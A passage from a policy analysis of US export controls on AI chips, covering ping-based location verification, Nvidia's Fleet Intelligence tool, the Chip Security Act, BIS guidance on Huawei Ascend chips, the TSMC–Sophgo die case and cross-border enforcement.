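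2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server notes the time again and verifies the signature. Because the number is new, nobody could have recorded a suitable reply in advance.
4. The server works out the greatest distance from which the reply could have come.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go there and back, so:

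distance ≤ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for up to 100 km.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, where there is a landmark server. A chip actually there might reply within 2 milliseconds, which would put it within 200 km of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables don't run in straight lines.

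If the reply takes 35 milliseconds, it shows only that the chip is within 3,500 km of the server. That circle includes Singapore itself, Hong Kong, Bangkok, Jakarta and Manila. The owner has therefore failed to show that the chip is in Singapore, and BIS has a reason to ask why, but the result doesn't prove that the chip is in Hong Kong.

The check can prove that a chip is close to a landmark, but not that it is far from one, because anyone can delay a reply. A second landmark in Hong Kong would not reliably reveal a smuggled chip nearby, since the smuggler could delay replies to that one too. An honest owner with a good connection should pass easily, so the check mainly burdens owners who can't produce a fast reply.

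### How accurate is it?

Routers, indirect cables and the chip's signing time add to the delay, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the circle's radius. How much this matters depends on the distance to the nearest place the chip is not allowed to be. The table gives approximate distances to the nearest part of mainland China or Hainan, and the longest reply time that would rule out both.

| Landmark server in | Distance to China | Longest reply that rules out China |
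|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19.5 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 milliseconds |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 milliseconds |

Signals travel about 50 percent faster through air than through glass, so a cautious operator would cut these times by a third in case part of the route is a radio link. A chip in Singapore would still have a comfortable margin. A chip in Hanoi would have to reply in under a millisecond, and many honest owners there might fail the check. They would need a landmark very close to the data centre, or a different kind of check.

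The method is also poor at telling neighbouring countries apart. A reply that rules out China can't show whether a chip is in Singapore or a few kilometres away in Malaysia. This matters more for checking that a buyer has kept its chips at the site named in a licence than for detecting smuggling to China.

### Cost and tests

Developing the necessary firmware (the software built into the chip) would cost less than $1 million, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who take their figures from an earlier study by Brass and Aarne. A network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about the price of 50 servers like those in the Super Micro case. These estimates don't include the cost of officials to investigate failed checks.

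Adding a location check costs little, partly because advanced chips already contain unique keys that prove their identity. Manufacturers could add the check through a firmware update. But someone would have to install the update on chips already abroad, and smugglers have no reason to.

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, based on delays in communication with its servers, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The prototype is good evidence that existing chips can exchange the necessary messages, but weaker evidence of how often honest owners would fail the check and determined smugglers would pass it, the error rates that matter for enforcement.

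Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, manufacturers would run the landmarks, and exporters or end users would start a check when BIS asked for one. This would spare BIS's small staff the work, but companies that profited from a sale would hold the evidence about it. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by receiving the results directly and running a few landmarks of its own.

### Chips that don't answer

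A chip can't reply until someone installs it, switches it on and connects it to a network. So the method can't track chips on a ship or in a warehouse, where smugglers in the known cases allegedly changed labels and packaging.

A chip's failure to report can still be useful information if BIS knows which chips should be online. If buyers had been required to connect new chips within 90 days of delivery, the Super Micro servers that allegedly reached China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-August, four months before the Commerce Department's visit. Dummy servers could not have produced the missing signatures, even with convincing labels.

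Chips can also fail to report for innocent reasons. Construction runs late, chips break, and some banks and governments keep their most sensitive computers off outside networks. If owners replaced 0.45 percent of their chips a year, as the American supercomputing centre did, about 4,500 of every million exported chips would stop reporting each year because of faults alone. Investigators could ignore most of these, because faults are usually scattered across many sites, but a thousand chips from one delivery that all failed to report would justify a visit.

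BIS would need a register of chips, owners and declared sites to tell the two apart. With that register, it could use location checks to list suspicious sites, which would make even a small number of inspections worthwhile.

### Can smugglers deceive the check?

Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to interfere with the measurements. A smuggler could delay the replies to hide where a chip is, use faster connections to make it seem closer, or take control of a landmark server and report false times.

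A compromised landmark is the most serious of these threats because it can approve any chip. Comparing results from several landmarks run by different organisations would make this attack harder. Slowing the replies hides the chip's location but makes the chip fail the check. A faster connection reduces delay, but no signal can travel faster than light, so it helps the smuggler only if the check allows too much time for a reply.

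The check depends on the security of the key as much as on the timing, because it locates whatever device holds the key. If someone extracts or copies the key, that device may not be the chip. Avellar and Grunewald would store the key in protected hardware with a limited connection to the rest of the chip. They also recommend registering each chip at a specific site and placing many landmarks near high-risk countries.

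Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip over a network, so enforcing the remote-access rule still requires separate checks on customers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It began as opt-in software for monitoring chips across a customer's data centres, including their power use, workload and errors. The data could also indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

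An optional tool can help honest customers prove where their chips are, but it is much less likely to catch smugglers, who can decline to install it.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's interview with the House committee, Nvidia said it would make its GPU-tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records feed into BIS's audits. According to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026), the tool verifies the identity of Nvidia products as well as their location.

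The tool still covers a small share of AI chips. If all 100,000 chips were B200s, they would provide as much computing power as about 250,000 H100s, or just over 1 percent of the world's AI total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China by then is more than four times the number the tool covers. Coverage should grow as more neoclouds install the tool, but it is unlikely to include chips already in China.

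The requirement might have helped with Megaspeed. Nvidia could have seen within hours which of Megaspeed's chips were online, although it would still have had to visit warehouses to find the rest. The requirement would not have covered Hao Global, a Texas company that was not a cloud provider, or the Chinese universities that bought chips through little-known resellers. A front company could also avoid it by claiming to need the chips for its own research.

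It is unclear what Nvidia will do if a neocloud switches the software off. The company can withdraw technical support or refuse to sell it more chips, which would worry a business that plans to keep growing. Neither step would recover the chips, and a front company set up for one large purchase may not care whether it can buy more.

BIS could make regular location reports a condition of export licences. A buyer in Malaysia or Thailand that stopped reporting would then break American law as well as a promise to Nvidia. A legal requirement could also cover AMD and other chip designers, and it would remain in force if Nvidia changed its policy.

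### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make this a legal requirement. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, have led the effort in the House since the bill was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

Congressional leaders later agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill. The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI and the Swedish news site Techkoll, in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), both list the act among three chip measures in the December text. Techkoll adds that the House Rules Committee would consider the bill on 9 December,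 before final votes in both chambers. The act was not yet law on that date, but its chances looked good because, as Faisal notes, Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The details below come from the defence bill amendment that Huizenga drafted in late June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed some of the wording before December.

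#### Which chips and companies it covers

The amendment covers data-centre chips and computers in 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" entries, along with functionally equivalent products. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches, and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. The duty applies when someone exports a product, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would therefore not be covered until someone moved or resold them.

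The requirements don't apply to products in the United States until they are exported, so a smuggler could still buy chips in Texas without a location check, as Hao Global did. Foundries such as TSMC are exempt unless they also design the chip.

#### What counts as a security mechanism

Under the act, the Commerce Secretary could choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region and company. The act would not necessarily require chips to report their location, though supporters often describe it as a tracking law. The last column of the table gives the main weakness of each mechanism.

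| Permitted mechanism | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audits or inventories | Periodic checks at the approved site | The owner may prepare for a visit |
| Attestations | A US-based company, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation confirms that it can account for every chip | The check relies on the company's own controls |
| Location checks by ping | Chips exchange signals with a trusted landmark server | Chips in transit or storage can't reply |
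| Other mechanisms | Anything the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip | The standard leaves much to the Secretary |

A ping is a short message used to measure round-trip time, so this option matches the delay-based method. It suits the act's purpose well because the mechanism has to show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that the Secretary names. It is far easier to show that a chip in Singapore is not in China than to identify the building it is in.

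Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the objection is sensible, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used advance knowledge of an audit to set out thousands of replicas. The Commerce Department could solve this by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations, which the word "periodic" allows.

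#### When the requirements would begin

The dates in the table assume that the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the amendment | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and first mechanisms | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
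| Any requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Two years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Rehman points out that the 2025 version would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days. The extra six months give engineers time to test the software and officials time to consult the industry. But if smuggling continued at Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, another 140,000 chips would reach China in that time.

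Rehman's quotations from the March committee text show that the June amendment is also weaker in substance. The March text required the mechanisms to allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June amendment required this only as far as it was consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations. If the department recommended little in its report to Congress, the requirements it set a few months later could therefore be minimal.

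#### Reports, records and waivers

The March text also required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under the June amendment, the rule "may include" this duty. The duty would also cover evidence of tampering, and companies would have a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before reporting it.

This change could remove much of the benefit, because a company running a landmark server could detect thousands of missing replies without having to tell BIS.

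The Secretary could also keep a record of every covered product, with its location and current end user, and require companies throughout the supply chain to provide the information. Rehman argues that this should be compulsory. It nearly has to be for location checks, because BIS can't identify a missing chip without knowing where it should be. The record would also make inspections and random return requests easier.

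Breaking the act's requirements would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR. The Secretary could waive the requirements only after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that existing powers could not deal with competition from uncovered foreign chips. The Secretary would give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative explanation.

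### Is location tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America.

Foster gives a different account of what Nvidia said privately. He told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives answered questions about such measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He added that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

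His account is second-hand, and he is a politician who wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his claim more believable, because the company would be unlikely to demand proof of location from neoclouds if it thought such proof was impossible.

The industry association's stronger argument is that the technology is untested. Nvidia can make a tool that works for cooperative customers without knowing how well it resists smugglers. A trial before the final rule could partly address this. BIS could pay a team to try to deceive the system while honest owners in several countries use it for a few months and record every false alarm.

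The choice of mechanisms also weakens the claim that the act is infeasible. If pings proved unreliable in Vietnam, the Secretary could require audits there instead. This flexibility also has a drawback for the act's supporters, because the Secretary could accept company attestations everywhere and never require a ping.

### Could a location check become a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that attackers who found a flaw in the security mechanism might learn the location of chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, or even use the mechanism to disrupt or disable them. It was criticizing the original Senate bill, which required officials to study ways of changing how diverted chips worked.

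The June amendment addresses some of these concerns. One clause states that the amendment does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware, a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or any mechanism that would meaningfully undermine cybersecurity. Later assessments would have to consider whether proposed mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities.

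These safeguards have limits. The clause restricts what the act directs the Secretary to do, but it does not ban kill switches generally, and another clause preserves the Secretary's powers under other laws. The exemption for chips in the United States also gives limited technical protection. If manufacturers used the same firmware everywhere, a flaw in it would affect American data centres even though the law did not require the mechanism there.

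Location checks carry different risks from kill switches because a chip can answer a location check by signing a random number, without accepting any command that changes its work. The added code may still contain mistakes, but a small program with one task is easier to examine than a system for disabling chips around the world. Independent researchers could inspect the code, and manufacturers could keep the signing key apart from the customer's programs and data.

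China's government has already used the proposal to question the security of Nvidia's chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued that such features would endanger everyone who used the chips.

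Beijing objected again in July after American lawmakers moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's warnings also serve its policy of persuading companies to buy Chinese chips, so they are weak evidence that any backdoor exists. But buyers in India or the Gulf could worry about backdoors without having that motive, and may reasonably ask what data leave their buildings and whether Washington could one day demand more than a chip's location.

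Supporters think the security benefits outweigh this risk. The advocacy group FDD Action, in its *Action Alert* (2026), urged members of Congress to support the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. Huizenga said in a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the Trump administration.

Supporters of tracking also argue that it could make exports easier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) includes a finding that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The June amendment asks the Secretary to recommend such changes. Honest buyers, such as a data centre in Malaysia, might then accept location checks in return for quicker licences. But the amendment doesn't oblige the Secretary to relax any control.

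The strongest case is for a limited legal requirement. BIS could begin with new chips going to high-risk countries, give buyers a deadline to connect them, and require reports of failed checks. Banks and governments that keep their systems offline could choose unannounced audits instead. The firmware would need outside testing and should do nothing except answer challenges. This system could alert BIS to a possible diversion before the same buyer received its next delivery, though it would not disable chips that had already reached China.

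## Can the United States stop the use of Huawei chips worldwide?

Location checks can't help stop the use of Huawei's Ascend chips, because Huawei has no reason to build the checks in. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies instead on the presumption that Huawei made the chips in breach of American rules. It set out this presumption in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, issued on 13 May 2025.

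### What General Prohibition 10 forbids

General Prohibition 10 applies when somebody knows that a violation connected with an item subject to the EAR "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur". That person may not buy, sell, order, finance, lend, export, move, store, hide, use, service or dispose of the item. A company that discovers such an item in its own warehouse therefore needs permission from BIS to get rid of it.

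For years the rule mainly affected companies that had reported their own mistakes. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that a company that had exported an item unlawfully could do nothing more with it until BIS granted a waiver. Lichtenbaum is a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department.

BIS began using the prohibition more widely after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus in breach of American controls, which eventually grew to hundreds. Anyone who serviced a listed aircraft could no longer claim ignorance. The list worked in much the same way as the later chip guidance, although *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, calls that guidance "first-ever".

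### Why BIS presumes a violation

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. The presumption covers any chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a company that is located, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. General Prohibition 10 can also apply to boards and servers that contain such chips.

BIS infers the violation from how companies make these chips. Huawei's designers probably used American software, and the factory probably used equipment derived from American technology, so the foreign direct product rule would cover the results. BIS identifies three points at which somebody would then have needed a licence:

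1. The designer sends the design files to the factory.
2. The factory sends the chips back to the designer or on to a seller.
3. A company with certain markings on the Entity List, such as Huawei, takes part in the deal.

If nobody obtained the licences, the chip is probably the product of a violation. BIS is well placed to judge whether anyone obtained them because it issues them.

BIS tells anyone who wants to deal in such a chip to ask the supplier whether BIS authorised the transfer of the design files and the shipment of the chips from the factory. For an Ascend buyer, the supplier is Huawei or one of its dealers. If the supplier said no, the buyer would clearly know of a violation, and a vague answer would be a red flag.

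As the one exception, BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse it, for example by cutting it open to find out what it can do. This protects the laboratories that produce much of the public evidence about Huawei's chips. It wouldn't protect a company that bought a few Ascend servers to see how well they ran its software and then kept using them.

### "Anywhere in the world"

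In its original press release, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. It left the guidance in force but soon deleted those words, as Export Compliance Daily's *China Threats ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* reports.

The deletion didn't narrow the guidance's geographic scope, because BIS still addresses it to companies "in the United States and abroad". More importantly, BIS called any use a violation in the press release, but warns in the guidance only that use "risks" one. The guidance's wording is closer to what BIS could prove, because whether a use is a violation depends on how the chip was made and what the user knew. Lawyers would probably give a cautious company the same advice under either wording.

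### How strong is the legal argument?

The guidance is not a regulation, so BIS can't use it to create a new offence. A case against a user would have to rest on General Prohibition 10, which is a regulation. The guidance would be evidence that the user had been warned.

Freshfields' *BIS guidance targets PRC advanced computing integrated circuits* compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter sent to a whole industry. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS has now told everyone that the probability is high. Lichtenbaum concludes that this effectively settles whether a company had knowledge, and that a company may be liable if it can't show that BIS authorised the chip's production.

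That conclusion can be challenged. BIS would normally have to prove that a violation took place, as well as that the buyer knew one was likely, and the second doesn't prove the first. A company could argue that BIS may not use a guidance document to make buyers prove their innocence. A buyer in a small country might also say it had never seen the document, though that would be hard to believe if it were planning a large Ascend data centre with the help of lawyers.

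BIS had a firmer basis for its warnings about listed aircraft than for its warnings about Ascend chips. It identified individual planes and had evidence of their flights, whereas it presumes a violation for every chip of a given model. The aircraft list was also easier to enforce, because a plane on an international route needs fuel and maintenance at foreign airports, while an Ascend server can spend its whole working life in one building, maintained by Huawei's own engineers.

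According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have extended the argument in meetings with industry groups, saying that a company could face enforcement for supplying any item that a third party will build into a server containing one of these chips. They also said that updating software on such a server would count as servicing the chip if the software supports the chip's use. Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for this position unclear. A company that sells a lawful cooling fan or network card is arguably not using or servicing the Ascend chip in the same server. BIS could clear up the doubt by publishing its interpretation and reasoning.

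### A data centre with no American ties

Suppose a telecoms company in Kenya buys 50 Ascend servers from Huawei, each with eight 910C chips. The company has no American owners, offices or staff. The table shows what BIS would have to prove to penalise the company.

| What BIS has to prove | Likely evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chips meet the 3A090 thresholds | Huawei's specifications or a laboratory test | Low |
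| The chips are subject to the EAR | Proof of which factory made them, and with what equipment | Moderate |
| Somebody needed a licence and didn't have one | BIS's own records | Low, if the EAR applies |
| The company bought or used the chips | Contracts, tenders or the company's own publicity | Low for a public project |
| The company knew of the probable violation | The guidance and its correspondence with Huawei | Moderate |

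The first step is easy because the 910C performs roughly 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, far above the limit of 4800. The second step depends on who made the chip. A laboratory can open a chip and recognise TSMC's work, as one did with Ascend chips in 2024. If a Chinese factory made the chip, BIS would need evidence about the factory's equipment. Chinese factories bought a great deal of American equipment before the controls tightened, so BIS can reasonably infer that they used it to make the chips, but it might not have proof for a particular batch.

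BIS might well win such a case and still achieve little. It can't seize servers in Nairobi, and a company with no American assets could ignore a fine. BIS could put the company on the Entity List, but the damage would depend on how much American technology the company needed. A data centre that ran entirely on Huawei equipment could carry on as before, but a telecoms company that also relied on American network equipment, or hoped to buy Nvidia chips later, would have much more to lose.

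BIS may have more influence over the companies that serve the data centre. Freshfields points out that banks and logistics companies could be liable too. A bank that lends to the project earns a small margin on one loan but puts its American business at risk, so it may refuse even if it thinks BIS's case is weak. Huawei can reduce this pressure by supplying the servers, the network and the software itself, and by helping the customer find a Chinese lender.

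### China's threat to companies that comply

Within days, China called the guidance "unilateral bullying" and urged BIS to withdraw it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). On 21 May 2025 the Ministry of Commerce warned that anyone who carries out or helps carry out the American measures "will be suspected of violating" China's anti-foreign sanctions law, which gives Beijing broad discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China. BIS had by then deleted the phrase "anywhere in the world" from the guidance, but the ministry still described it as an attempt to ban the chips worldwide.

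This puts multinational companies in a difficult position. For example, a Huawei customer might ask a European bank with branches in New York and Shanghai for a loan to buy Ascend servers. The bank may breach General Prohibition 10 if it agrees, and Chinese law if it refuses because of the guidance.

The bank could refuse the loan for an ordinary commercial reason, such as the customer's credit. But to satisfy BIS, it would want a written record showing that it had asked about the chips and turned the loan down because nobody could produce a licence, and that record could harm it with the Chinese ministry. Companies with little business in China will probably follow the guidance, while those with little business in the United States may ignore it. A company that depends on both markets would do best to avoid Ascend projects before anyone asks it to take part.

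### The chip parts TSMC made for Huawei

The United States has more control over the manufacture of Huawei's chips than over their use, because the most advanced foundries outside China depend on American equipment and customers. That control failed badly in 2023 and 2024.

Huawei had been unable to lawfully order advanced chips from TSMC since 2020. In October 2024 the research company TechInsights found that TSMC had made the main computing part, or die, inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. TSMC told the Commerce Department about the discovery, according to All About Industries' *The long arm of Washington and a letter to TMSC in Taiwan*. The dies had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own products. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

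The House Select Committee on China (2026) says Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, and that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies. Two million dies would be enough for a million of Huawei's 910C chips, which contain two each. A 910C has about four fifths of the speed of an H100, so a million of them would equal 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000. The real total for Huawei was probably lower, because some dies would have been faulty and Huawei also needed scarce high-bandwidth memory to finish the chips. Even so, one undetected customer at one foundry may have provided as much computing power as years of smuggling, for a fifth of the money in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

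The case also strengthens BIS's presumption because, for an Ascend chip with a TSMC die, BIS can name the factory and the intermediary and show that a licence was missing.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and later cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. In January 2025 the Commerce Department sanctioned 16 Chinese companies, including Sophgo (Taipei Times, 2025). TSMC still faced a possible fine of $1 billion in August 2026, almost two years after the discovery.

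### The gap in the foundry rule

Sophgo had misled TSMC about what the chips were and who would receive them. BIS responded in January 2025 with the rule that requires foundries to presume advanced chips are restricted.

But the rule did not itself require a licence, as Senator Elizabeth Warren explained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). It set out how foundries should classify a chip and relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for the worldwide licence requirement. After BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, a foundry could argue that it was free to ship a presumptively restricted chip to an unknown designer in Singapore or Malaysia. A company with a known Chinese parent would still have needed a licence, so the gap mattered most for front companies that hid their owners.

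Members of both parties pressed BIS to close the gap. In June 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim warned about overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies ordering custom chips, and wrote that controls with such a gap "offer no meaningful protection", according to the Miami Herald. Warren argued in July that BIS had recreated the conditions that let Huawei get its dies. In August John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, called the position ambiguous but said that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. If he is right, the gap did less harm than Warren feared, but only because the foundries chose the stricter reading.

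New BIS rules took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after their release, according to Radio Free Asia's *路透：美国新规堵住芯片制造漏洞 台积电收紧对中国AI芯片限制* (2026). Until then, TSMC could test whether certain Chinese designs fell below the American thresholds and make those that did without a licence. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that it can no longer do so for affected Chinese customers. TSMC has told its staff to halt these customers' orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence. They can generally still use older processes, but not with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Staff must also check each customer's parent company, main shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through Europe, Japan or the United States.

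This control is much easier to enforce than a ban on use. TSMC and Samsung are large companies with a lot to lose, and their engineers have to handle a design before it can be made. However, some Chinese designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. The United States also can't enforce the control on factories inside China, which now make Huawei's chips. It can only restrict their supply of equipment and memory.

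### Ascend chips abroad

Huawei has found few foreign buyers so far. In May 2025, a week after BIS issued its guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of the 910B to possible customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any deals.

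In June 2026, the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in the region, but he gave no date (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). If Huawei goes ahead, its customers will rent the chips over a network, and some may not know which chips they are using. General Prohibition 10 covers "use" as well as purchase, but nobody has tested whether a bank in Brazil is "using" an Ascend chip when it sends a question to a chatbot on Huawei's cloud.

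Huawei is also competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government. Сизов (2026) reports in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that the Trump administration has worked on a rival bid. Offering buyers a better product may be more effective than threatening them, though it takes more effort.

The most important test is Malaysia, whose government was leaning in September 2026 towards using the Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) notes that no foreign government had previously openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones or publicly defied the guidance. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. A company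 like this has far more foreign business to protect than the Kenyan company in the example.

In late October Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim by telephone that Washington wanted American companies to take part in the AI project. Malaysia is now preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). American pressure therefore won a share of the project but did not keep Chinese technology out. In November BIS began requiring licences for many sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, so Washington could now delay the chips for the American system if it objected to the Chinese one. But a delay might also persuade Malaysia that American suppliers were unreliable.

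The small number of sales is only weak evidence that the guidance works, because Huawei has struggled to make enough chips for China and its best products still trail Nvidia's. If its output grows, continued low sales would be stronger evidence.

### Newer chips and penalties for users

The guidance lists Ascend chips only up to the 910D, but newer ones are covered if they meet the 3A090 thresholds. Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR in China in March 2026. The speed it had announced for the chip, 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, gives a TPP of 8,000, well above the limit. The Ascend 960 is due in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and Huawei earlier planned to make it twice as fast as the 950PR. BIS could remove any doubt for foreign buyers by adding both chips to its list, which it promised to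 update when needed.

The presumption could weaken as China replaces foreign technology. If Huawei one day designs a chip with Chinese software and has it made on Chinese equipment, BIS may no longer be able to say the chip is subject to the EAR. A buyer would then have a much better defence.

There is no well-known case of BIS penalising anyone for using an Ascend chip. BIS's main Huawei case of 2026 was against a supplier, Bosch, which agreed to pay $36 million over shipments between 2020 and 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Bosch has a large American business, so it had good reason to settle.

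By May 2026, BIS had also approved the sale of 75,000 American AI chips to Alibaba, a large user of Ascend chips and, according to Patrick, one of the buyers of the 950PR. If BIS wanted to punish Chinese companies for using Ascend chips, refusing those licences would have been the easiest way to start.

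## Do other governments help to enforce American rules?

American export law still applies to a chip abroad, but American officers have no police powers there. They can't force their way into a Malaysian data centre, seize a company's accounts in Singapore or arrest a suspect in Taipei. BIS's visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The same day, Singapore's police used a power that BIS lacks and impounded the passport of Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang.

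BIS has some leverage when a government refuses to let it visit a company. Under an October 2022 policy, if the government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder for it to buy. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Listing the company punishes the buyer, but BIS still doesn't learn where the chips are.

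### When breaking American law is legal locally

BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, as Avellar and Grunewald note, but bringing someone arrested abroad to trial in the United States usually requires extradition. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan. Extradition treaties usually cover only acts that are crimes in both countries, a condition called dual criminality.

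This condition is often hard to meet in export cases. Many governments punish breaches of controls they have agreed on jointly, such as those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that lists sensitive goods. But 3A090 is an American entry with no counterpart on that list. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who sold a restricted server to a Chinese company in 2024 without lying about it may have broken American law but not Malaysian law.

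Prosecutors can sometimes get around the lack of matching sanctions abroad if somebody lied. In 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that Canada had no comparable sanctions, but a judge ruled in 2020 that the extradition case could continue because fraud is a crime in Canada too. The case also showed that helping the United States can be risky. China detained two Canadians days after the arrest and held them for more than two and a half years.

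### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's government says it "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers in the course of business there. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip-off, it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The Ministry of Home Affairs said at the time that the United States had made no request.

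The accusations centre on the Aperia Group, a Singaporean technology business. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that between November 2023 and February 2025, Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, and two colleagues allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Another defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Preliminary investigations found that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone on to Malaysia.

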